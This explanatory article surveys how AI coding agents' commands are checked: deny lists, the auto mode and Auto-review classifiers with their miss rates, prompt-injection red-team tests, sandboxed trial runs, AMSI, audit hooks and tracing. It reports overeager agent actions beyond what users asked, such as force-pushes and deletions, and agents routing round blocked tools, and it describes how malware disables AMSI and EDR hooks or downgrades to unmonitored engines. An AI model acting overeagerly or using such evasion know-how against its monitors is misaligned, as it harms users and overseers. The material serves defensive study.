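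An agent that isn't trying to avoid a rule will usually write a command in its ordinary form, which is the form people put on their lists. Anthropic similarly says that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces. The lecture slides describe such patterns as "guardrails against accidents", which seems about right. These patterns would catch many honest mistakes and some overeager behaviour, but they protect poorly against an attacker who has read the list, as anyone can when a project publishes its settings with its code.

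Within those limits, the command layer has several advantages. The gate acts before the command runs, so a refused deletion leaves nothing to restore. Comparing a line of text with a few dozen patterns takes almost no time and requires no call to a model. The same command and the same rules always produce the same decision. Codex also lets rule authors attach examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, and checks them when it loads the rules file, which catches some mistakes before the rule is needed.

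The gate can also explain a refusal. In Codex, the author of a rule can add a reason, which Codex may show when it blocks a command, and OpenAI recommends including an alternative in it. This helps with an overeager agent, which may try another command with the same effect if it learns only that the first one failed. The agent has less cause to look for another way itself when the message names an acceptable one.

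A harness that records every command, including those that match no rule, lets its owner investigate when the lists fail. For example, if "shop-photos" disappears after an unlisted command, the owner can at least find that command and add it to the lists.

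## Having a language model judge each command

Since spring 2026, Claude Code and Codex have been able to send commands that their lists don't settle to a second language model instead of asking the user. This model can consider what a command would do and whether the user asked for it. Anthropic calls this feature auto mode, and OpenAI calls it Auto-review.

### Approval fatigue

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Even careful users might approve this many. If one command in a thousand were harmful, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual commands.

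Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users at OpenAI let Codex run any command beginning with the word "python". Without review by a model, the commands that agents run for these users would often get no review.

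### How auto mode handles a tool call

Anthropic's *permission modes*, part of the current documentation for Claude Code, gives the order in which auto mode handles each call. Apart from some exceptions, it works like this:

1. The harness applies the user's own rules, except for the broad allow rules that auto mode drops.
2. Calls that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, go ahead without review. The user can inspect such edits later in the project's history.
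3. Everything else goes to the classifier, the model that decides whether to allow or block a call. This includes most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.
4. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the call, the call runs. If not, the second stage receives the same material, reasons through it step by step and makes the final decision. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

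In both stages, the classifier checks the call against block rules, then exceptions, then what the user authorised. Anthropic made the last test strict, so anything the agent chooses to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit the agent to delete a batch of them.

The command that deletes "shop-photos" would go to the classifier. The default rules block commands that irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session, and a request to tidy "shop" doesn't mention the folder next to it, so the classifier should block the command. The classifier also has a rule for deleting a folder whose location is stored in a variable, which text matching can't handle. If the conversation doesn't show the variable's value, the classifier blocks the command until the agent writes out the location or the user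 names it.

### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because a persuasive one, such as a claim that the user had already approved the action, might lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls because these include web pages and files, where injected instructions come from.

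The classifier can often judge a command correctly without this material. Suppose an agent reads a file that tells it to send the user's passwords to a web address, and then tries to do so. The classifier never receives the file, but it can still detect that sending passwords to a stranger conflicts with the user's request. A separate program scans the tool results and warns the agent about text that looks like an injected instruction.

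Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. When it also received the agent's explanations and the tool results, it did worse on a set of overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The combination Anthropic chose leaves out tool results, so if an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up.

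Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, including the project's file of standing instructions for Claude. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code also checks whether there are any and sends the classifier the result. For these commands, the classifier therefore has information about the actual state of the project as well as the conversation.

### Error rates in March 2026

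Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March 2026, using three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

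The second stage greatly reduces false alarms, but it also lets through some harmful actions that the first stage had stopped. About 60% of the overeager actions that the system ultimately misses are ones the first stage had stopped.

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use because those actions came from real sessions. It is also the least certain, because it is based on about nine misses out of 52, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic chose actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out harm that nobody noticed. The results are also for an older classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5.

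### Misjudged consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). The agent then tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared copy of the project's history. The classifier treated the request as permission, although the user had not mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

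According to the current documentation, a user who wants to lift a block has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. The approval normally covers one action. A user can also forbid something in conversation, for example by writing "don't push", and the classifier will block it. But Claude Code shortens long conversations, and the prohibition can be lost if the message containing it is removed. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

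Other models make similar mistakes. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight reviewing systems 80 permitted and 80 forbidden cases. They kept the operation the same, such as a refund, and changed only the evidence about whether someone had permitted it. Two systems judged every case correctly. Three others each approved between 6 and 17 of the forbidden operations and refused between 8 and 15 of the permitted ones. The study did not test auto mode, and its cases set out the evidence more fully than a remark like "clean up the PR" does.

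Adding a second model doesn't necessarily help. In a separate test with 1,215 requests, Jing and colleagues required two models to agree before an operation could go ahead. The second model blocked the one request the first had wrongly approved, but it also refused 171 legitimate requests that the first had allowed.

### Why most blocks may be false alarms

When harmful actions are rare, most blocks can be false alarms even if the false-positive rate is low. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 calls are harmful and that the March error rates apply. The classifier would block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless calls (0.4%) and about 8 of the 10 harmful ones (83%), so only about one block in six would stop a harmful call.

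| | Harmless calls blocked | Harmful calls blocked | Harmful calls allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 849 | 9 | 1 |
| Both stages | 40 | 8 | 2 |

In this example, the second stage prevents about 800 false alarms and lets through roughly one more harmful call. The result depends heavily on the assumed number of harmful calls. If 100 of the 10,000 calls were harmful, about two-thirds of the blocks would be correct.

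When Claude Code blocks a command, it returns the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way to continue. After a false alarm, the agent then has to make one extra attempt. If Claude Code asked the user about every block, most of the prompts would be false alarms, and users might get into the habit of approving them.

### Comparing the classifier with people

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison between auto mode and human reviewers. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

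The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, the testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

The share of dangerous commands that the testers stopped also fell over a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This decline is much better evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% approval rate, because the study's designers knew that these commands were dangerous.

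The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, since a mistake would have no consequences for them. The result therefore doesn't show how well an engineer would do when carefully reviewing a few important commands. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas auto mode's misses typically involve doubt about whether the user consented. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that an organisation's customers or staff depend on.

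Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the sessions and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Part of this difference may arise because users switch to manual approval for riskier work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, quotes one engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each call himself when he works on production infrastructure.

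Anthropic commissioned or carried out all these tests on its own product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection.

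### Apollo Research's re-test

Anthropic also had the safety company Apollo Research look for weaknesses in the classifier. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that the classifier had missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public.

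Apollo then tested the new version on further attacks that Anthropic never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on the unseen attacks is the more important result because it suggests that Anthropic did more than patch the cases it had been shown. Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the classifier, so the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

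One open question in Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) is when a reviewer should step in. A reviewer that blocks an agent as soon as it writes risky code may stop work that would never have caused harm. If the reviewer waits until the agent runs or publishes the code, it has fewer chances to prevent harm.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Auto-review covers fewer actions than auto mode. Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, and the reviewer considers only actions that the sandbox or its settings don't already permit. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

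According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer also receives the results of tool calls and the agent's messages to the user, both of which Anthropic withholds from its classifier. It can look up missing information, though it rarely does. This gives it more context for judging a request, but also more text that an attacker or the agent could have influenced.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to go beyond the sandbox. On synthetic tests, it denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions in which prompt injection caused the agent to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data. When the prompt injection test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data, the denial rate fell to 90.2%, mainly because the reviewer considered some of those actions not serious enough to block. The researchers often agreed with that assessment.

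Auto-review missed about 10% of overeager actions and auto mode missed 17%, but OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones, so the numbers don't show which reviewer is better. Auto-review also doesn't check an agent's mistaken deletion of files inside "shop" if the sandbox allows changes there.

In one test of both products, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. With auto mode off, only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models, so the test mostly measured the models' own resistance and provided very little evidence about Anthropic's classifier. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate was 19.03% with full access and no review, so the sandbox and Auto-review together prevented most of the attacks that would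 otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

### Independent tests of auto mode

Researchers outside Anthropic have found much higher miss rates on harder tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk was not. The agent's responses included 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

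Some of the failures occurred because the classifier doesn't check edits to files in the project, which made up 36.8% of the 253 actions. When the usual command-line tool wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file directly. The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did check, missing 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the deliberately ambiguous requests. Their results date from April 2026, before Anthropic made the changes that Apollo tested. They show that auto mode is much less reliable when the user's instructions leave room for interpretation, but they don't predict how often it fails in ordinary work.

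### Predicting an effect and observing it

A language model can recognise many forms of the same operation and relate them to the user's request, which a list of patterns can't do. But it still decides before the command runs, so it has to predict the effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects with the same cleanup command. Each project has a file that defines what the command does. In one project it deletes temporary files, and in the other it deletes the source code and its history. A reviewer that receives only the request and the command can't tell the two cases apart.

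Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The classifier in this test ran on an OpenAI model, so the figure measures Anthropic's design, not the product its customers use.

Wu and colleagues built their own system, Caper, which runs each command in a sealed copy of the agent's working environment, without network access. Caper records the command's effects by tracing its system calls and comparing the files before and after. A language model reads a short report of these effects and decides whether to keep them or restore the earlier state. When Wu and colleagues replaced the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode with Caper, keeping the agent and the reviewing model the same, the share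 of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

They also tested, outside Claude Code, whether prediction could replace observation, by having the reviewing model predict each command's effects from the command and the files it referred to. In this test, the reviewer kept harm low when predicting only by blocking a lot of legitimate work. With predicted effects, 3.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm and the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With observed effects, the figures were 7.8% and 1.0%.

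A trial run shows only what a command did once in a sandbox, and a program may behave differently at another time or with network access. Caper cuts off the network before the trial because restoring the files can't recall data that has already left the machine. Commands that need a response from an online service may therefore fail during the trial. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the system.

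## Inspecting code inside the runtime: the design of AMSI

Caper finds out what a command does by running it in a copy of the agent's environment. A sensor can also sit inside the program that runs the code and inspect each piece just before it runs. Microsoft built such a system into Windows in 2015 to catch malicious scripts, and some AI agents now have something similar.

### Disguised scripts and scripts without files

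Antivirus software traditionally examined files as programs opened them and looked for signatures, patterns that identify known malware. Microsoft's *Advances in Scripting Security and Protection in Windows 10 and PowerShell v5* (2015) explains that this worked poorly for scripts because they are very easy to disguise. A script can keep its real instructions encoded until it runs. Antivirus makers updated their scanners to undo the common encodings, and attackers switched to others. According to Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware*, most signatures for malicious scripts eventually described the disguise rather than the code underneath. Some disguises were so simple that ordinary scripts looked the same, so a signature for them would have caused too many false alarms.

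Other attacks involved no file, so a file scanner had nothing to examine. An attacker with access to a computer could type a script directly into PowerShell, Microsoft's shell and scripting language for managing Windows, or have a program download code and run it from memory.

Kernel drivers could record the files and processes that a script affected, but they had no access to the script. text/plain's *Defensive Technology*, a blog post by a product manager on Microsoft's Defender security software, describes most sensors as either too low in the system to have context or so high that the code is still disguised. Some security companies worked around this by inserting their own code into other programs. Astle and Graeber's *Better know a data source* describes this method as effective but says it was hard to maintain and could cause instability.

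AMSI relies on the fact that a disguised script, however many times it unpacks itself, "ultimately needs to supply the scripting engine with plain, unobfuscated code", as the Microsoft engineer Lee Holmes put it in Help Net Security's *On Windows 10, apps can actively defend users from malware*. At that point the engine has the readable code but hasn't yet run it.

### How a scan works

AMSI connects a host, which is any program that is about to run or use some content, with a security product. A scan goes as follows:

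1. The host holds the content and opens a session with AMSI.
2. It passes the content to AMSI along with its own name. If the content came from a file, it adds the file's location.
3. AMSI hands the content to a security product that has registered to receive it.
4. The product scans the content and returns a verdict: known to be good, nothing detected, blocked by an administrator's policy, or malicious.
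5. The host decides what to do. It would normally refuse to run malicious content, but AMSI doesn't force it to.

Any program can send content to AMSI and any registered security product can scan it, so the makers of the two don't have to work together. The verdict "nothing detected" means only that the scanner found no match, which is weaker than "known to be good".

The product's scanning component has to run inside the host's process, according to Microsoft's *Developer audience, and sample code*. This gives it direct access to the content but also exposes it to tampering by other code in the same process.

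Sessions let the product evaluate several pieces of content together. Suppose a script generates and runs its code in two pieces. One stores a folder's location in a variable, and the other deletes whatever folder the variable names. Neither piece alone shows which folder the script will delete, but the product can combine them if they share a session. Microsoft's *Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI)* gives this as the purpose of sessions, though each product's maker decides how much to use them.

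### What Windows submits for scanning

Microsoft has built AMSI calls into several parts of Windows and into Office. What they submit varies a good deal, as Astle and Graeber describe:

| Component | What it submits |
|---|---|
| PowerShell | The full text of the code, including typed commands and code generated by a script |
| VBScript and JScript, two older scripting languages | The operations a script carries out |
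| Macros in Office documents | The macro's operations |
| Windows Management Instrumentation, a service for managing computers | Management operations |
| .NET (version 4.8 or later), which runs many Windows applications | A complete compiled program that an application loads from memory |
| Volume Shadow Copy Service, which keeps snapshots of a disk | Requests to delete or resize a snapshot |
| User Account Control | Requests to install software with administrator rights |

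Office's method differs most from that of PowerShell, which submits code before running it. Office logs a running macro's calls to Windows and to Office's own functions, including the data in each call. If the macro makes a call that Microsoft considers high-risk, Office pauses the macro and submits the log, so the security product checks both what the macro has done and what it is about to do. If the verdict is malicious, Office closes the session and the antivirus software can quarantine the document.

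### A harmless example

Suppose a company runs a PowerShell script every night to clear temporary files from its computers. The software that distributes the script encodes the script's main line in Base64, which uses only letters, digits and a few symbols, so that special characters survive the transfer. A file scanner that doesn't decode the line finds a long string with no recognisable words.

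When the script runs, it decodes the string and passes the result to PowerShell. PowerShell submits the decoded line to AMSI before executing it, so the security product receives a readable command that deletes everything in the folder named by the variable `target`.

The line that AMSI receives is much closer to what runs than the text on disk, but it doesn't show what the command did, because PowerShell submits the line before running it. The line may be in a part of the script that runs only under certain conditions, or it may fail because another program is using the files. It contains the name of the variable `target` but not its value, so the same line could delete three temporary files or, if a mistake elsewhere set `target` to "shop-photos", 400 photographs. A scanner that looks for malware would also have little reason to object to an ordinary deletion.

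Separately, PowerShell can record code without checking whether it is malicious. An administrator can have it write every block of code to the Windows event log before running it. If the code was disguised, the log contains both the disguised and plain versions. The log may contain passwords and other secrets, so Microsoft added a way to encrypt the entries. An investigator could use the log to find the line that deleted the photographs, even though the scanner had let it through.

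### Programs that don't call AMSI

Unlike a kernel driver, AMSI covers a program only if the developer has built in a call to it, and text/plain describes this as AMSI's biggest limitation.

A program that uses AMSI may not submit everything to it. To save time, the program may call AMSI only when a script does something potentially dangerous, such as creating a certain kind of object. Web browsers never submit the JavaScript on web pages. They compete on speed, and scanning would slow them down for little benefit because the JavaScript runs in a sandbox that keeps it away from the user's files.

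AMSI's most important gap for AI agents is Python. Microsoft states in its Defender documentation that AMSI doesn't support Python or Perl. If an agent on Windows deletes a folder with a PowerShell command, the security product gets the text of that command. If the agent uses a Python script instead, AMSI has no record of it, so the absence of a record doesn't mean that nothing ran.

Microsoft could narrow the gap by persuading more developers to add the call. The text/plain post suggests, for example, that browsers and other applications could submit each web address before opening it. Security software often has to infer the address from network traffic, which reveals the server's name at best.

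### Python's audit hooks

Python has its own mechanism for this purpose, called audit hooks, which Dower proposed because tools outside Python had trouble monitoring it. A system monitor might report that a program had begun accepting network connections but not what led up to this. An organisation that monitored the download program curl might also miss downloads made with Python's own download function.

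Python's interpreter and standard library contain calls at sensitive points, such as where Python compiles code, imports a module, opens a file or connects to a network. Each call passes the event's name and details to every installed hook. A hook can log the event, stop the operation with an error or end the process.

The details contain actual values, so when a script opens a file, the hook gets the file's location even if the script kept it in a variable. Python's *Audit events table* lists the events in CPython, the standard version of Python, including one for deleting a whole folder. A hook could therefore record the location of "shop-photos" just before the deletion. In this respect, an audit hook provides more information about a deletion than AMSI does in PowerShell.

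Dower also proposed a separate hook that checks a code file before Python loads it. Code that a script generates while running doesn't pass through this check, so he recommended using both kinds of hook to trace everything that runs.

An ordinary Python installation produces these events but does nothing with them until someone adds a hook. Dower found no significant effect on speed when no hooks were attached, with most benchmarks running between 5% faster and 5% slower. He did not measure how much the hooks themselves slow Python down, which depends on what they do.

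Dower states that audit hooks are not a sandbox and aren't meant to prevent malicious behaviour. All previous attempts to build a sandbox inside CPython had failed, because Python needs the functions that a sandbox would have to restrict. For example, Python has to turn text into executable code whenever it imports a module, so a sandbox can't remove that ability. Dower also argues that detecting an intruder matters more than blocking one early, since a blocked attacker will usually switch to a method that is harder to detect.

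Python provides no function for removing an audit hook, but Python's *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* (2022) warns that malicious code can easily disable or bypass hooks added from within Python. Such hooks are better suited to monitoring an agent that makes mistakes than one running an attacker's code.

### Hooks in the harness

An agent's harness is in much the same position as a script engine. It holds a complete tool call that hasn't run yet, and it can submit the call to another program first. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes how Claude Code does this with programs called hooks. Before a tool call runs, Claude Code sends the hook the tool's name and input, such as the text of a shell command. The hook can refuse the call and give a reason, which Claude Code passes to the model. If the hook returns no decision, the call still goes through the usual permission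 checks.

Claude Code can also run hooks when the user submits a prompt and after a tool call succeeds or fails. If the agent starts subagents to handle parts of the task, the same hooks apply to their tool calls and receive an identifier for the subagent. An organisation can install hooks that its users can't switch off.

Microsoft now uses these hooks to connect Defender to agents. According to Microsoft's *AI agent runtime protection overview*, Defender receives the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs and each tool's response, and scans them for prompt injection. It makes a quick check at each point instead of monitoring the agent's process continuously. *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* names Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI as the two supported agents. It also notes that without hooks, Defender can still detect later activity on the machine but has less context for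 judging it.

Defender gets more context from these hooks than AMSI gives a scanner. If an agent proposes to delete the "shop-photos" folder, Defender also receives the request to tidy "shop". But Microsoft describes the scan as a search for injected instructions, and an agent that deletes the folder by mistake hasn't received any.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building business agents, has a similar arrangement in the cloud. According to Microsoft (2026), Defender checks each tool call before it runs. An organisation can also use another monitoring system. Copilot Studio sends the monitor the user's prompt, the chat history, and the tool's details and input values, and Microsoft gives the monitor one second to respond. As with AMSI, the host decides what happens after a verdict. Here it also decides what happens if no response arrives in time. According to Directions on Microsoft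 (2025), the agent then treats the call as approved and continues, which is known as failing open in network monitoring.

### Traces of the agent's work

A harness can also send out a continuous record of its work, and many do so with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for how software reports its own activity. The main record is a trace, which links everything a program did in response to one request. Each trace consists of spans, and each span covers one operation from start to finish.

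According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, each user prompt in Claude Code starts a new span. The model requests and tool calls that follow appear beneath it, so an investigator can trace a deletion back to the prompt that led to it. Each tool call has one span for waiting for permission and another for execution.

Tracing is off by default, and switching it on doesn't include the most useful content:

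| Part of the record | With tracing on | With content logging also on |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | Length | Text |
| Tool | Name, duration and whether it succeeded | The same |
| Arguments | For a shell command, at most the type and name of the first program | The command or the file's location |
| Result | Approximate size | Text, cut off at 60 KB unless the limit is changed |

If only tracing were on, the record of the incident in which the photographs were lost would show that the agent successfully used its shell tool, but not which folder it deleted. An organisation that wants to investigate such incidents has to switch on content logging in advance.

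OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* similarly makes a tool's arguments and results optional and warns that they may contain sensitive information. It advises developers not to record prompts and model outputs by default, partly because they take up a lot of storage. The conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they had no official release as of August 2026, so two products may describe the same tool call differently.

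Administrators can set the server to which Claude Code sends its records, including traces. Before version 2.1.217, a developer could redirect some of these records away from the organisation with a more specific setting, because Claude Code treated the general and specific settings as independent. When it starts, Claude Code now removes developers' settings that conflict with the administrator's.

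### Where the record stops

If content logging was on when the agent deleted "shop-photos" with `rm`, the trace contains the user's prompt, the command and the result. The result is empty because `rm` normally prints nothing when it succeeds. The trace doesn't contain any of the 404 deletion requests or the names of the photographs.

The shell and `rm` are separate programs that the harness starts, directly or indirectly, as child processes. The harness has no record of what they do between the command and the result. Hooks have the same limit because they run before and after the tool call.

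The trace may record even less when the agent runs a script. If the agent wrote the script using a file tool, an earlier span may contain its text. If the script was already in the project, or another program downloaded it, the trace may contain only the script's name and what it printed.

OpenTelemetry lets a trace continue into a child process. When tracing is on, Claude Code gives each shell command an identifier for the current trace, and a program with OpenTelemetry built in can use it to add its own spans. But Claude Code doesn't pass on its settings for where to send records, so someone has to supply these to the program separately. A program without OpenTelemetry, such as `rm`, adds no spans to the trace.

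AMSI can follow some child processes because PowerShell itself calls AMSI. If a script starts a second copy of PowerShell, that copy also submits its code. But if the script starts a program that doesn't call AMSI, the security product gets only the line that started the program. Similarly, audit hooks cover Python processes that someone has set up to use them, but not a separate program that a Python script starts. In both cases, recording what the other program does to the disk requires a sensor outside that program, such as one in the kernel.

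## Sensors that share a process with the program they watch: the record of AMSI and EDR hooks

Even when a program does call AMSI, the sensor is vulnerable to the code it scans. In PowerShell, the scanning component runs in the same process as the scripts. Windows keeps unauthorised processes out of another process's memory, but it doesn't normally protect one part of a process from another. Code that runs in a process can therefore generally alter a sensor loaded there. A malicious script that gets past the scan may be able to stop the sensor from reporting whatever runs next.

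### Hooks in EDR products

Many EDR products have the same weakness because they also put sensors inside the programs they watch. When a Windows program opens a file or starts another program, it usually calls a function in a library loaded into its own process. An EDR product can add code to that process and divert the call, so that its own code runs first and can record or block the call. This is called a hook. Anthropic provides the hooks in Claude Code for this purpose, whereas an EDR hook changes a program whose maker may not have agreed to the change.

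A hook works even in programs whose developers never added a call to AMSI. But it sits in the watched program's memory, so code in that program may be able to remove it. Astle and Graeber report that skilled attackers made concerted efforts to evade hooks and that operating system vendors disapproved of hooking.

### Plain code that scanners didn't recognise

Microsoft designed AMSI on the assumption that scanners would recognise malicious code once a script had deobfuscated it, but attackers could write that code in forms that matched no signature. Command denylists have a similar problem.

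Security products responded by relying less on signatures. Microsoft lists other methods that Defender uses, including machine-learning models, memory scans and detection based on a program's behaviour. The business version of Defender reportedly also uses AMSI to enforce rules about what scripts may do, which can stop a script that no signature describes.

### Old engines that didn't report

AMSI also depended on every version of a script engine reporting to it, but Windows still offered PowerShell 2.0, which didn't. That version came with Windows 7, years before AMSI existed. Holmes (2017) explains in *Detecting and Preventing PowerShell Downgrade Attacks* that PowerShell 2.0 became more attractive to attackers once newer versions had better security features.

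Microsoft deprecated PowerShell 2.0 in 2017 but kept it as an optional feature for customers with old scripts. It began removing the feature from Windows 11 version 24H2 in August 2025 and from Windows Server 2025 in September, according to Microsoft's *PowerShell 2.0 removal from Windows* (2025). If a script requests version 2.0 on these systems, Windows now normally runs version 5.1, which, unlike 2.0, reports to AMSI. Most old scripts still work, though some old installers may fail.

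The gap therefore stayed open for about ten years after Microsoft introduced AMSI, and it isn't completely closed. The removal of PowerShell 2.0 doesn't cover earlier versions of Windows, and Microsoft still lets customers reinstall it as a last resort.

*Downgrade Attack* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the US non-profit MITRE, recommends removing old versions of software that an organisation doesn't need and watching for any that start. The advice also covers old versions of Python and the bash shell that lack auditing. An AI agent could unintentionally leave a gap in the record if it ran a script with an old copy of Python that came with a project and had no audit hooks.

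### Sensors that didn't stay intact

The assumption that the sensor would stay intact also failed, because malware disabled AMSI and removed EDR hooks from inside the watched processes. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) lists about 130 attackers, campaigns and malicious programs that interfered with security tools or were able to, and nine entries mention AMSI. The list includes only published cases, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

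One response is to treat interference with a sensor as a sign of attack. MITRE now has a separate category for such interference, "Defense Impairment". Microsoft's list of Defender alerts includes one for possible tampering with AMSI, and a newer version of the list adds one for possible tampering with a sensor in memory.

An investigator can learn more from a tampering alert than from a record of a deletion, because programs often delete folders for good reasons, but an ordinary script has little reason to alter a virus scanner. The tampering code may also have to pass a scan before it can run, since the sensor is still working at that point.

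A sensor that has stopped can't report that it has stopped, so someone has to notice that its records are missing. MITRE advises organisations to check regularly that every machine is still reporting to the central console, and to treat an unexpected lack of records as a possible sign of interference. Red Canary, a security company, recommends redundancy. A second sensor makes missing records easier to notice. For example, if a kernel sensor records that PowerShell started and deleted 400 photographs, but PowerShell's own log is empty, the owner knows that something is wrong with the log or its settings.

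Alerts about tampering can also be false. In November 2025 Defender began to report tampering with AMSI in harmless PowerShell and Windows service processes. York University's *Microsoft Defender False Positive Detections on PowerShell and svchost* (2025) reports that many of the university's computers displayed repeated notifications and that some may have been unable to use their webcams. A faulty Defender update apparently caused the problem. If this happened often, staff might start to ignore the alerts, much as users do with permission prompts.

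### Restricting what scripts can do

An organisation can also give scripts far fewer ways to tamper with their own process. Windows Defender Application Control, which limits a computer to approved software, can restrict PowerShell to a smaller set of language features. This limits scripts' access to Windows functions and .NET.

However, some legitimate scripts need the missing features. An agent that writes its own scripts would probably have this problem often, since its user can't approve every script in advance. Python has no comparable mode.

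### Protected processes

Windows can protect a security product's main service by running it in a separate, protected process. This service often downloads new signatures and removes malware, so disabling it can leave the whole computer undefended. Microsoft's *Protecting anti-malware services* describes the protection, which Microsoft introduced with Windows 8.1:

- Only code signed by Microsoft or the product's maker can load into the process.
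- Unprotected processes can't write to its memory or run code inside it.
- Unprotected processes can't stop the service, even if an administrator started them.

Before this, each maker had to write its own defences, which Microsoft describes as error-prone.

Microsoft can't offer this protection to every program, because malware would use it too. Microsoft (2026) gave this reason when it told developers that they couldn't prevent anti-malware software from ending their service. A software maker that wants a protected service must install a special driver that identifies the maker's signing certificates.

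The protection also doesn't extend to PowerShell or the AMSI component inside it. If an attacker disables that component, the protected service keeps running normally but no longer receives scripts from that PowerShell process. Protecting the script engine's process too would be difficult, because a protected process loads only trusted code, while a script engine is meant to run code from many sources. Windows blocks the VBScript and JScript engines from loading into protected processes.

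Microsoft has moved the scanner out of the host's process in one part of AMSI. When Windows asks the user to approve a program that wants administrator rights, any participating AMSI scanner must run in a separate protected process. Doing the same for PowerShell would protect the scanner, but PowerShell would still have to submit each piece of code, and a running script might interfere with that step.

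Security products as a whole can resist tampering well. Microsoft employee amibarayev (2025) reports in *Defender for Endpoint successfully passes the AV-Comparatives 2025 Anti-Tampering Test* that Defender withstood every tampering attempt in a test by AV-Comparatives, which evaluates security software. The result applies only to the methods the testers tried and doesn't show that a sensor inside a script's own process is safe from that script.

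### Moving evidence to the kernel

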